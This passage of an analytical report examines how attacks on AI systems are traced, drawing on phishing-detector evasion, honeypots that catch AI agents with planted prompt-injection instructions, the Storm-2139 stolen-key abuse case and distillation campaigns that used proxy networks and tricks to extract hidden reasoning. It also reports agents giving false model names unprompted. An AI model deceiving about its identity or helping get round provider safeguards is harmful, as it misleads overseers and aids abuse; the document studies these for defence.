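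New public tools also cause false alarms. Moayeri and Feizi observe that researchers frequently introduce new attacks. If the bank last updated its classifier in January and someone released an attack library in March, every attack made with that library would look unfamiliar until the next update. A new release would explain a sudden run of similar "unknown" attacks from unrelated accounts at least as well as a new adversary would.

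The photograph may also have changed on its way to the analyst, since a phone or a website can resize a picture without anyone intending to hide anything. *Smudged Fingerprints* (Yao and Juarez, 2025) tested 14 methods of tracing a generated image to one of 12 generators. Shrinking the image to 90% of its size and enlarging it again defeated six of the methods more than half the time, and one of them 99% of the time. The marks that attack algorithms leave are also faint and might be just as fragile as those of image generators.

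Finally, the attacker may have bought the tool. Trend Micro's *2026 H1 APT Report* (2026) describes how MuddyWater, a group aligned with Iran, combined its own tools with a backdoor from a criminal platform. According to an SMBtech article on the findings of Trend Micro's security business, such shared and rented tools are blurring the line between state and criminal activity. Both sources concern network intrusions, but if a similar market exists for attacks on models, an attacker with an unfamiliar tool might only have had the money to pay someone skilled enough to make it.

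An analyst can test some of these explanations by trying to reproduce the mark. The analyst runs the current versions of several public libraries with a wide range of settings, passes the results through the bank's upload system, and compares them with the forty photographs. A close match would show that a public tool is enough to explain the attack. The lack of a match would be weaker evidence, because the analyst can try only the tools available to the bank.

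### Erasing and imitating a signature

Yao and Juarez also tested attempts to mislead the investigator. They distinguished between removal, which stops the investigator from tracing an image to its true source, and forgery, which makes the investigator trace it to a source the attacker chose. The attacker's changes to the image had to be too small to see.

Removing a mark was much easier than forging one. For most methods, the best removal attack succeeded more than 80% of the time. Attackers who knew the investigator's method, but had no access to the investigator's own copy, forged a chosen source at most 26% of the time. Attackers with full access reached 98% or more against four of the 14 methods. Removal is easier because the attacker only has to push the image out of the region that the classifier associates with its true source, while forgery requires moving it into a particular region,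 which may be much further away.

Nobody seems to have run an equally broad test on the marks that attack algorithms leave. If the same pattern holds for them, many attackers could make a public tool look unfamiliar, but fewer could make their work look like a particular rival's. A classifier that can abstain would then report some disguised public tools as unknown, adding to the false alarms. *SPRINT* (2025) proposes keeping part of the attribution system secret so that attackers cannot practise against it, but secrecy would not protect a mark that disappears when someone resizes the picture.

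A capable attacker can blend in by running a public tool, without forging anything. Even a perfect detector of bespoke attacks would correctly classify such an attack as familiar. In the earlier invented example, 40% of well-resourced attackers' work was bespoke. A detector that catches 80% of bespoke attacks and wrongly flags 5% of the others would flag about 35% of those attackers' work and pass the other 65% as routine.

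## Attacks recorded against deployed classifiers and decoy systems

The bank's estimate of its attacker depends on how often different kinds of attacker build their own tools, and the rates used so far were invented. Records of real attacks could provide better rates. Some of the best records come from phishing, where criminals have money at stake and security companies run image classifiers on a huge number of fake web pages.

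### Phishing pages that confused a commercial detector

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) examined the logs of a leading security company's commercial phishing detector. The detector uses an image of a web page to classify whether the page imitates a known brand, and sends uncertain cases to a human analyst.

In July 2022 the detector processed hundreds of thousands of pages. The researchers looked only at the 40 most commonly imitated sites, for which it had marked 9,174 pages as uncertain. They went through 4,600 of these before they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples. Most of the rest had confused the detector for ordinary reasons, such as a new logo that was missing from its training data. The 100 pages used these tricks:

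| Trick | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several overlapping forms or images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised "log in" text | 6 |
| Part of the page masked | 3 |

The counts add up to more than 100 because some pages combined several tricks. None of the tricks requires a gradient, and phishers have used some of them for decades to stop software from reading the text in an image.

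Apruzzese and colleagues concluded that phishers rely on simple methods, but they could not rule out gradient-based attacks and note that the only way to be certain would be to ask the attacker. Their sample also favours crude tricks. A fully successful attack would have made the detector confident that the page was harmless, which would have kept the page out of the uncertain cases they sampled from. The researchers also picked out the 100 pages by eye, a method that can find a blurred logo but is likely to miss changes too small to see.

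Still, attackers have good reasons to keep their methods simple. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's defences against spam, which check for automated behaviour, fake or stolen accounts and unusual activity before any model judges the content of a post. An attacker who sends thousands of slightly different images to learn how the model responds is likely to fail the check for automated behaviour. A blocked attacker usually can't tell which check was responsible. The head of AI at the security company Sophos said that building a tool to produce varied attacks with no obvious feature in common takes more resources than computing an adversarial example.

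The same paper shows how badly an attack's logs can misrepresent the effort behind it. In a 2021 competition, contestants had to alter ten phishing pages so that they looked the same but evaded seven detectors. Four teams achieved a perfect score:

| Place | Queries to the detectors |
|---|---|
| 1st | 320 |
| 2nd | 343 |
| 3rd | 608 |
| 4th | 9,982 |

The fourth team's queries were automated and probably took little human work. The third team was one person, who finished on day 12. The winners were two scientists from Kaspersky who used their detailed knowledge of web pages. They finished on the last of the competition's 42 days, although they spent some of that time waiting to see how others did. A bank that ranked these attackers by the size of their log entries would have put the winners last.

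### Later studies of phishing

Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues obtained hundreds of phishing pages that had evaded another commercial detector at its stricter threshold in late 2022 (*Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, 2023). Most were poorly made. The researchers showed 126 people a selection of good and bad pages without mentioning phishing, and the best pages deceived most participants, including IT experts. A technically crude page can therefore still do harm, because the phisher's real target is the person reading it.

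The largest of these studies found a few hints of something subtler. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran published detectors on about 451,000 phishing pages collected between 2021 and 2023. They then reviewed 1,000 failures by hand for each of six detectors. For the four detectors that rely on logos, about 60% of the failures involved a visible difference, such as a missing logo, a changed colour or added text. In the other 40%, the logo looked much like the real one.

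One detector, Phishpedia, required a similarity of 0.83 to recognise a logo. Of the 206 lookalike logos that Ji and colleagues analysed, 190 scored between 0.6 and 0.83. The researchers suggest that attackers may be learning to stay under the threshold while keeping the logo convincing.

This is weak evidence of deliberate perturbation. Every missed logo scores below the threshold by definition, and one that looks almost right should score only slightly below it. The researchers ran the detectors on pages that criminals had already made, so there is no particular reason to think the criminals designed those pages against these detectors. Some of the visible differences may also be unintentional. Outdated logos caused 19% of Phishpedia's failures, and a phisher may have copied an old logo without meaning to evade detection.

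Other phishers avoid the model altogether by cloaking, or showing a harmless page to security software and the fake page to the victim. If a classifier never receives the fake page, its logs contain no trace of the attack. The crawlers that supply pages to classifiers are easily redirected, so Favoretti, Dantas and Pereira, in *Inside the Phishing Reel*, used a browser modified to get around cloaking and collected 432,237 phishing samples over eight months. Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, in *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, needed a similar tool to study messages that employees at five companies reported after the messages had passed every security filter.

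Evidence from network intrusion detectors is consistent with the phishing studies. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats an observation by Apruzzese and colleagues that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade such a detector. Because the paper cites this observation rather than reporting a new search, it doesn't independently confirm it.

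### Catalogues of incidents

Some of the case studies in ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI, are real incidents, and others are exercises in which researchers tested what was possible. In one exercise, researchers at Brown University rebuilt OpenAI's language model GPT-2 from public information. An exercise is good evidence that an attack can work, but it does not show how often criminals try it.

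Like the attack on the bank, two of the real incidents involved face recognition. In one, a man in the United States filed at least 180 false unemployment claims in California in 2020 and 2021. He put photographs of himself in wigs on forged driving licences, then wore the matching wig when the identity-checking company ID.me asked for a selfie. He received at least $3.4 million. In the other, two people in China used modified phones to feed prepared videos of other people's faces to a government tax system, and collected about $77 million through false invoices.

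Neither attack required a perturbation. The wigs took almost no technical skill. The fake videos took some preparation, but the fraud also depended on stolen personal data and a shell company. The authorities identified someone in both cases, and evidence from such cases about who attacks models leaves out attackers who were never caught.

More often, the traces identify a computer but not the person using it. Krawczyk and colleagues reproduce an analysis by the security company NSFOCUS of nine malicious models that a user called Star23 uploaded to Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. NSFOCUS also investigated four internet addresses, of which one belonged to a Sri Lankan education and research network, one to a South Korean research institute and two to a commercial hosting company in Germany. An academic address might mean that a researcher was running a test or that an intruder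 had taken over a university computer, and anyone could have rented the German servers.

Krawczyk and colleagues also cite two totals that seem to show many attacks on AI. The first is 500 adversarial attacks from what its source calls the "MITRE ATLAS AI Model Vulnerabilities Dataset", of which 53.6% targeted models, 35.2% data and 11.2% deployment. The second is 89 "real-world" attack scenarios that Tidjon and Khomh compiled in 2022 from ATLAS and the AI Incident Database.

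Neither number is a reliable count of attacks by real adversaries. Tidjon and Khomh later helped update their work in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025), which covers a similar total of 93 threats. Of these, 55 were ideas or demonstrations from research papers, 26 came from ATLAS and 12 came from the AI Incident Database. The paper calls the 26 from ATLAS real-world incidents, although ATLAS also includes exercises.

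The figure of 500 comes from a preprint and is hard to reconcile with the 26 scenarios that Foundjem and colleagues found in ATLAS. It may count something other than incidents. The percentages are no more trustworthy than the total, since a dataset assembled from published techniques would mostly reflect what researchers like to study.

Foundjem and colleagues repeat the finding that convolutional neural networks, a common design for image classifiers, are among the most attacked models. A further problem is that they give GPT-2 as an example of such a network, when it is a language model with a different design, called a transformer.

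In August 2022, the AI Incident Database held more than 1,600 reports, but Apruzzese and colleagues found only two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". Some incidents never reach a public database. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a survey of practitioners, published the first estimate of incidents that the media had not covered. It also cites earlier interviews with 15 practitioners that found evidence of rudimentary attacks.

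### Decoy language-model servers

A honeypot is a decoy system that a defender sets up to be attacked. Because it has no real customers, almost everyone who uses it is either looking for a weakness or there by mistake. The defender can therefore record everything a visitor does without separating it from normal traffic.

The security company GreyNoise ran decoys that looked like servers using Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own computer. GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs* reports 91,403 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026 and describes two campaigns.

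The larger campaign began on 28 December and produced 80,469 sessions in eleven days, or 88% of the total. All came from two internet addresses. The visitor tried the names of more than 73 models, apparently looking for badly configured servers that would give free access to paid services. The most common messages were "hi" and a question about how many states there are in the United States. The replies to these harmless-looking messages can show which model is answering.

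In the other campaign, the visitor tried to make the decoys contact outside servers, which would confirm that the decoys had a particular weakness. The sessions came from 62 addresses in 27 countries, but 99% of the sessions shared a fingerprint, a pattern in how software formats its web requests. GreyNoise concluded that they came from shared automated tooling, probably a public scanner called Nuclei, running on rented servers.

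GreyNoise attributed the smaller campaign to security researchers or bug bounty hunters, because its methods are standard in that work. It attributed the larger one to a "professional threat actor", mainly because the same two addresses had long been used to try to exploit more than 200 other software flaws. That history is useful evidence of what the servers' users were doing, but it does not identify them, and servers can change hands. The technique alone would not have suggested a professional, because a beginner can write a script that sends "hi" to a list of models.

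GreyNoise also argues that 80,000 requests "represent investment", but 80,469 sessions in eleven days is about one every 12 seconds, which a single cheap computer could manage. The volume is therefore poor evidence that the campaign was professional, though it may well have been.

Decoys can also show what attackers are not yet doing. GreyNoise set up decoys that used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting language models to tools and data. One was open to everyone, one required a key, and one imitated a developer's system with a key left exposed. According to *What GreyNoise Learned from Deploying MCP Honeypots* (2025), a commentary on the experiment, none recorded an attack specific to MCP. The commentary notes that GreyNoise did not publish a decoy's code on GitHub, where an attacker might look for a particular organisation's systems.

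### Telling an AI agent from a person or a script

Some visitors to decoys are now AI agents, language models that can run commands on their own. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) describe a decoy they built for the research group Palisade to detect these agents. It imitated a vulnerable server that accepts remote logins, and the researchers gave some of its addresses tempting names, including one that suggested a link to Israeli defence.

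The decoy uses two tests to detect AI agents. The first displays hidden instructions of the kind used in prompt injection, such as a request to type the made-up command "cat8193". An ordinary script does not act on the request, but a language model or a curious person may follow it. The second test measures response time to distinguish the model from the person. In the researchers' own trials, AI agents typically responded within 1.7 seconds, and a person needs longer to read and type. Response time alone would not identify an AI agent, because most ordinary scripts are just as fast.

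In about three months, Palisade Research's decoy, *LLM Agent Honeypot*, recorded 8,130,731 interactions and eight possible AI agents. One of the eight obeyed the decoy's instructions but often took more than ten seconds between commands, so it was probably a person. By June 2026, the project's dashboard showed 16,629,593 interactions and 14 possible agents, three of which had passed both the instruction and timing tests.

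The figure of three in 16.6 million interactions may understate how common AI agents are among attackers, because one script can account for thousands of interactions and an agent that ignores the hidden instructions looks like a script. The researchers tuned their tests on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and developers have since trained models to resist such instructions, so the trap may be catching a shrinking share of the agents that visit it.

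Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, tested decoys that offer something the agent is looking for, such as a set of passwords, but require information before handing it over. These decoys do not depend on the agent obeying an injected instruction. One requires the agent to name its model and write a short record explaining why it needs access. Models phrase such records differently, so the researchers compared the writing with samples from known models. Across 15 models, they used the stated name and writing style together to identify the right one 90% to 92% of the time on two decoys.

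They also identified the harness, the software that gives the model its tools and carries out its commands. Some harnesses hide the middle of a password before the model sees it. If the agent then tries to log in with the shortened password, the attempt is a clue to which harness it is using. Using several such probes, the researchers picked the right harness out of four in 92% of runs.

Agents often gave false names even when nobody had told them to lie. Thirteen of the 15 models at some point gave the name of a retired version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One agent running Grok 4.6 made 123 attempts to connect, under 69 differently written names. An analyst who trusted these names could be misled as badly as by a deliberate false flag. Pasquini and colleagues got better results by discarding retired and placeholder names and taking the first plausible one remaining. When they told agents to hide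 their identity, the stated names became unreliable, but writing style still helped identify them.

These results all come from a laboratory and concern attribution only at the method level, since thousands of people may use the same model and harness.

### Attackers who stay out of the records

Decoys mostly attract people who attack whatever they find. An intruder who wants a bank's face-matching model has no reason to visit a random Ollama server, and may learn to avoid decoys near the real target. Pasquini and colleagues cite an attacking agent that identified open-source honeypots 97% of the time when its instructions included clues to look for, and 19% of the time without them. Reworr and Volkov acknowledge that attackers who pursue more secure targets may use more sophisticated methods that the decoy in their study would not capture.

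Suppose, for illustration, that 900 attackers scan the whole internet with public tools, while 100 others each build a bespoke attack for one target. A network of decoys has a 50% chance of recording each scanner but only a 0.1% chance of recording each bespoke attacker. It will record about 450 scanners, and there is a 90% chance that it will record no bespoke attacks. If bespoke attackers did not exist, that chance would be 100%. The likelihood ratio is therefore only about 1.1, so a record with no bespoke attacks should barely change the bank's opinion about whether such attackers exist.

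An attack on a real system is recorded only if the victim notices it, recognises that it was aimed at a model and is willing to talk about it. A careful, custom-made attack could go unrecorded at any of these steps. But among the attacks that people notice, journalists and researchers are more likely to write up a strange new one than another image with a blurred logo. Catalogues may therefore exaggerate the share of noticed attacks that are unusual, while missing most of the attacks designed to go unnoticed.

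These records are more useful for learning about ordinary attackers. Even if all 100 suspicious phishing pages had involved gradients, they would have made up only about 2% of the 4,600 pages that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed. That is close to the lower of the two rates assumed earlier for bespoke work by ordinary attackers, at which a bespoke attack was strong evidence of a well-resourced opponent. The comparison is rough because a bespoke attack need not use gradients and the pages date from 2022, before AI tools made custom work much easier.

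The records contain almost nothing about how often well-resourced attackers use bespoke tools, which is the other rate the bank needs.

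## How campaigns against hosted language models were traced

The companies that host language models have better records of well-resourced attackers than the bank does. An attack on the bank succeeds once its model accepts a photograph, but someone who wants to copy a language model needs millions of its answers, and every request passes through the provider's servers. In 2025 and 2026, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic published investigations of large-scale abuse of the models they host. Microsoft named individuals, and OpenAI and Anthropic named rival companies.

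### What a provider can see

In the laboratory experiments, investigators mostly had a single altered image to work with. The provider of a hosted model can see the account that sent a request, the account's payment method, the network address, the exact time, and the technical details that software attaches to the request (its metadata). The provider may also have the prompts, and can compare all of this across thousands of accounts and many months.

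A prompt that looks innocent on its own can become evidence when compared with others. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with complete reasoning. Many businesses might send that prompt, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability, probably come from someone collecting training data.

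Providers' records are also incomplete. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, which sells access to OpenAI's models, stores prompts and outputs for up to 30 days, according to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), a filing in a US federal court. It stores none for customers who have permission to switch off abuse monitoring. An investigator who becomes suspicious in June might therefore know which accounts were active in January but not which prompts their users sent.

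The investigator must identify which accounts belong to the same operation, then connect that operation to a person or company outside the provider's systems. A payment card used on 500 accounts is good evidence that the accounts belong together, but if the card is stolen, it doesn't help identify who runs them.

### How proxy networks hide the sender

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and a grey market that supplies it depends on proxy networks, which are resellers' pools of accounts. A customer sends a request to the reseller's server, which forwards it through one of these accounts and returns the answer, so the provider sees only the reseller's account.

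Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, describes the supply chain behind these pools. Some businesses open accounts in bulk, while others supply foreign phone numbers or payment services. Intermediaries forge identity documents, and if a forgery fails, agents may travel to a low-income country to recruit a real person who can pass the check. Most of the records that would normally identify a customer then lead to someone else:

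| What the provider checks | What a proxy network can supply |
|---|---|
| Account | One of thousands in false names, or a key stolen from a real customer |
| Identity | A forged document, or a recruited stranger |
| Payment | A virtual, fake or stolen card |
| Network address | A home internet connection or rented server in another country |
| Volume of requests | Many customers' traffic, spread thinly over many accounts |

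Proxy networks' customers include professors, students, developers and hobbyists, according to Uren, and may pay 70% to 90% less than the official price. Resellers can afford such discounts partly because they also sell logs of their customers' conversations, which AI developers use as training data. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed an AI laboratory's traffic with unrelated requests. When Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours, according to Just Security, a law and policy site.

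A single account can be misleading about who is using it, as a case in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) shows. Someone opened the account with a randomly generated email address and ran it through anonymising servers in the United States. Within days, more than a dozen unrelated customers had used it to exchange tens of thousands of messages with Claude. One of them spent about an hour drafting a grant application for virus research at a state-associated laboratory.

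The login addresses matched proxies used by an account farm that Anthropic had already banned, so the network evidence led to the reseller. The text of the application pointed to the laboratory. An investigator who assumed that each account had one user would have attributed all the messages to the laboratory.

### Storm-2139: toolmakers, sellers and users

In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that people were using its customers' API keys to make images that its rules prohibit. An API key is a string of characters that lets a customer's software use the service, much like a password. The people making the images had stolen the keys from several companies, including some in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, so the account records led to the victims. If the bank's document-checking assistant ran on such a service and a programmer left the key in public code, anyone who misused the key would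 make the bank look like the source of the abuse.

Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in December 2024. According to Security Boulevard's *Microsoft Sues Group for Creating Tools to Bypass Azure AI Security* (2025), three had built the infrastructure and seven had used it. When Microsoft amended its complaint in February 2025, it had linked six people to the infrastructure and still counted seven users.

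Microsoft calls the network Storm-2139. *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (Microsoft, 2025) divides the network's members into creators, who developed the tools; providers, who adapted and supplied them; and users, who made the images. The main tool had a simple interface that let less skilled people use stolen keys without writing code. A custom proxy server relayed the requests to Microsoft and returned the images.

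The creators designed the software specifically to work with Microsoft's service, but the person who typed a given prompt may have needed no more skill than it takes to fill in a web form. Intent also varied within the network. Of the seven users in the complaint, Microsoft accused four of making harmful images, including non-consensual intimate images of celebrities. The other three had unlawful access but did not appear to have made anything that broke the content rules. Judging the threat by the quality of the tool would have meant assessing its creators rather than the users who made the images.

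Microsoft eventually named four people, who it said were in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It credits "investigation and discovery" (discovery is the court procedure for obtaining evidence) but does not say which clue settled each identity. One published clue was a code repository for the main tool, which belonged to a user whose name contained the handle "fiz". In an online discussion that Microsoft reproduces, someone remarked that Fiz had leaked a first name on two coding sites, and someone posted a link to a matching LinkedIn profile. A researcher followed "cpyy" from a registration record to a photo album in much the same way.

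The lawsuit also produced new evidence. A court order let Microsoft seize a website that the network depended on. After the court unsealed the filings in January, people in the network's channels, which Microsoft was monitoring, speculated about who the unnamed defendants were. Microsoft's lawyers received emails from suspected members who blamed others, and one message described a proxy with more than 3,500 users. Investigators can use such tips as leads, but the tips are weak proof because criminals have an obvious reason to lie about their rivals.

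The intermediary's records could be more reliable. According to the complaint, the proxy server logged users' prompts and saved the images to a rented Amazon computer in Virginia. Anyone who obtained those files might be able to trace requests to the proxy's customers, which Microsoft could not do from its own logs.

In a civil case, Microsoft named four people as individual operators. These are allegations, and they don't identify an employer or a sponsor. Storm-2139 is the name for a loose collection of people who made, sold and used the same software. Some of them were willing to inform on each other, so they probably didn't all work for one organisation.

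### Three laboratories and 24,000 accounts

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and AI companies routinely do it with their own models. In a distillation campaign, someone collects a model's outputs on a large scale, without authorisation, to train a competing model. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of running such campaigns against Claude. It counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

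DeepSeek's campaign was the smallest, at more than 150,000 exchanges. The accounts sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times and shared payment methods. This is good evidence that the accounts belonged together, but a reseller that paid for many accounts and spread its customers' requests across them could leave the same traces. The traces might therefore identify only a proxy network, not the laboratory using it. Anthropic says it used request metadata to trace the accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers. If so, it linked the campaign to DeepSeek by identifying the people who ran the accounts.

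Moonshot AI's campaign produced more than 3.4 million exchanges. It used hundreds of accounts of different types and several access routes, which made it harder to recognise as one operation. The metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. A forger could copy details from a public profile, so this match is weaker evidence than one based on information only the company has. But a forger would also need a reason to frame Moonshot while paying for millions of answers, so it is more likely that the people running the campaign failed to hide their identities.

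MiniMax's campaign was the largest, with more than 13 million exchanges, about four-fifths of the total. Anthropic attributed it through metadata and infrastructure, then compared its timing with MiniMax's public product roadmap. The roadmap is a useful check but would be weak evidence by itself. For example, if another laboratory had a 50% chance of planning a release that fitted the traffic equally well, the likelihood ratio would be only 2, even if MiniMax was certain to fit.

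Anthropic detected this campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The release unintentionally showed that a defender can learn about an attacker by changing the model. The quick switch suggests that someone was actively managing the campaign and could reconfigure it at short notice. The switch does not help identify MiniMax as the attacker, since anyone copying Claude would want the newest version.

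Larger campaigns are easier to notice, but size seems to have had little to do with how precisely Anthropic could attribute them. Anthropic traced the 150,000 exchanges from DeepSeek to individual researchers, but describes the 13 million from MiniMax only as the work of the company.

In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. According to Just Security, OpenAI had also told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees developed code to access American models. Agreement between companies makes a mistake less likely only to the extent that they reached their conclusions separately. Anthropic shares technical indicators with other AI laboratories, and if two companies matched their logs against the same list of addresses, an error in the list would mislead both.

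### From 28.8 million exchanges to 151 million

Anthropic next accused the Chinese technology company Alibaba in a letter of 10 June 2026 to the leaders of the US Senate's banking committee, according to ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026). The letter described 28.8 million exchanges through about 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* that Anthropic blamed Alibaba's Qwen laboratory, which develops the company's language models.

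This averages about 640,000 exchanges a day over the 45 days, or only 26 per account. An enthusiastic human user could send that many, so a provider that checked each account separately might have found nothing odd.

In September, Anthropic attributed to Alibaba more than 151 million exchanges made between May and July. That is more than five times the 28.8 million in the June letter, but the two counts cover different periods, which overlap by about five weeks. Even if the September total includes all the exchanges counted in the letter, at least 122 million remain. If all of these took place after 5 June, they would average about 2.2 million a day, more than three times the earlier rate. That average is plausible, because Anthropic reports a peak of nearly 3 million a day.

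The campaign may have grown sharply after Anthropic accused Alibaba, or Anthropic may have rechecked its records for May and found traffic that it had missed or had not yet linked to Alibaba. The totals fit either explanation, or both. The difference between the totals is not a reliable measure of growth, because the count of attributed exchanges also rises when the investigator gets better at attribution.

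The accounts were also much more active by then. At its peak, the campaign used more than 3,500 accounts, which averaged up to about 860 exchanges each per day.

The September report covers seven Chinese laboratories in all. For five of them, Anthropic gives a count of exchanges:

| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges attributed | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
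| Moonshot AI | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

Moonshot's total is nearly twice DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek's daily average is more than three times Moonshot's. Each total is a minimum for the stated period, and a laboratory may have been active outside that period.

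In many of these campaigns, the laboratory wanted Claude's reasoning as well as its answers, so it manipulated its requests to obtain reasoning that Anthropic tries to hide.

### When several laboratories share the same accounts

Alibaba reached Claude through two main pools of fraudulent accounts. The first had nearly 5,000 accounts, which used home internet connections, disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards. When Anthropic banned that pool, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the other. The move supplied some evidence, because an investigator can link two groups of accounts when the same work stops in one and resumes in the other.

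Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so a request's presence in the pool was not enough to show which laboratory had sent it. Suppose a pool handles a million requests a day, of which 700,000 come from laboratory A, 200,000 from laboratory B and 100,000 from students and hobbyists. An analyst who discovers A's involvement and attributes the whole pool to A will overstate A's campaign by 43% and miss B.

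To trace requests sent through a proxy, an analyst needs something in them that the proxy doesn't change. According to Anthropic, Alibaba's software added the same text to each request. Repeated text like this is an indicator that doesn't depend on the account, payment card or network address. But it stops working once the attacker changes the text, and anyone who copied the text would look like Alibaba.

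An investigator who relies on the prompts can also misidentify who is using the model. Anthropic found that Moonshot, which sells access to its own model, Kimi, was secretly forwarding some customers' requests to Claude and returning Claude's answers. In one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, or about six requests per account per day. Most of the accounts appeared to be in Singapore and Japan.

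One Kimi user, whom Anthropic considers likely to have links to the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance data about a particular person. The user thought the data was going to Moonshot, Kimi's developer, but Moonshot relayed it to Anthropic through a fraudulent account. Anthropic would have seen a Chinese surveillance task in its logs and could easily have concluded that someone connected with the military had evaded its restrictions. DeepSeek relayed requests in a similar way, including some from an IT operator working with data from a Russian agency associated with the defence ministry. In these cases, the prompt was written by one party, forwarded by a second and sent through an account owned by a third, a reseller.

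A laboratory can also obtain Claude's answers without sending the requests itself. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, which had got them from intermediaries that logged their users' conversations. Anthropic's logs of those conversations could at best lead to the intermediaries, so the link to SenseTime had to come from other evidence. Anthropic says SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and monitor training runs, so SenseTime's own conversations with Claude may have supplied the link.

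MiniMax had set up its own proxy service through a shell company with no obvious connection to it. The service offered models from Anthropic and OpenAI but no Chinese ones, not even MiniMax's. Anthropic took this as evidence that MiniMax built the service to collect training data. The inference is reasonable but not strong, because any reseller has little reason to offer Chinese models if its customers can already buy them directly. The more important link between MiniMax and the service is the ownership of the shell company, which the list of models cannot establish.

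### What trials and choices of target reveal

Before one of the campaigns, a laboratory that Anthropic does not name ran a trial of more than 12,000 requests, each using a different method to extract Claude's reasoning. Most of the methods failed, and the laboratory then ran the larger campaign with the ones that worked.

As in the phishing competition, the number of requests is a poor measure of skill, because a script could easily have generated the 12,000 variations. Someone also recorded the results and built the larger campaign on them. This is more telling, because it suggests an organised project with a use for the data rather than a hobbyist who stops after the first success.

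Before releasing a new model of its own, Zhipu, which trades as Z.ai outside China, tried to collect answers about cybersecurity from Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model. It gave up after Fable's safeguards degraded the results. Anthropic says that Zhipu employees then moved to an older Claude model and to another company's leading model, expressly because they judged the safeguards to be weaker. A hosted model can give investigators better evidence of motive than exploit code does, because attackers may also use the model to plan and discuss their work.

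Timing is a less direct clue. Xiaomi launched a model with a free trial, which it later extended. Most of its campaign against Claude began as the trial was ending, and involved replaying its own users' conversations through Claude. Anthropic suggests that Xiaomi may have planned the trial to collect conversations for this purpose. But companies often run free trials to win customers, and Xiaomi could have decided afterwards to use the data. The timing fits both accounts, so it is much weaker evidence of Xiaomi's original intent than of what it did.

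### OpenAI's partial attribution

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI described a campaign to extract its models' protected reasoning, the internal record of how a model works through a task. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* dates the earliest activity to the first week of July. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, gives the sequence:

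| Date | What OpenAI observed |
|---|---|
| 1 July | Low-level activity, which then gradually increased |
| 24–25 July | 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted a similar pattern |
| 28 July | 15,000 suspicious users, and the end of the operation |

On 24 and 25 July, users sent an average of four prompts each, so the individual accounts would have been hard to pick out by volume, but the similarity of their prompts linked them.

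OpenAI attributed only a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot and said it was unclear whether all the activity was related. The rise from 4,000 to 15,000 users in a few days could mean that one operator was adding accounts, or that other people had learned the same method. OpenAI therefore named an organisation for part of the traffic and identified only the method for the rest. Rid and Buchanan recommend this kind of graded answer, although OpenAI's announcement gave no technical evidence for the link to Moonshot.

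OpenAI called the extraction method novel, but the method alone would not have identified the attacker. Anthropic describes both Moonshot and DeepSeek using a similar method against Claude, and outside researchers reported a similar weakness to OpenAI in August. An analyst would have had at least two laboratories and a group of researchers to choose between.

### The traces that led to a name

The strongest attributions came from ordinary information that someone had failed to hide:

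| Trace | Case | Level of attribution it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction method | OpenAI's July campaign | Method |
| Shared payments and synchronised timing | DeepSeek, February | None alone, but it links accounts to one operation |
| Reused handle and a leaked first name | Storm-2139 | Operator |
| Metadata that matched particular staff | DeepSeek and Moonshot, February | Operator, then organisation |
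| Product roadmap | MiniMax, February | Organisation, as a check |
| Text of a grant application | Account shared by a reseller's customers | Organisation |

The size of the campaigns partly explains these failures. A company that wants millions of answers needs staff, software, payments and a schedule, and each can leave a pattern that a lone attacker with one clever prompt would not. A proxy network can replace the company's account, payment card and address, but it has to pass on the request itself. Researchers who use their employer's software to write that request may leave identifying details in it without noticing.

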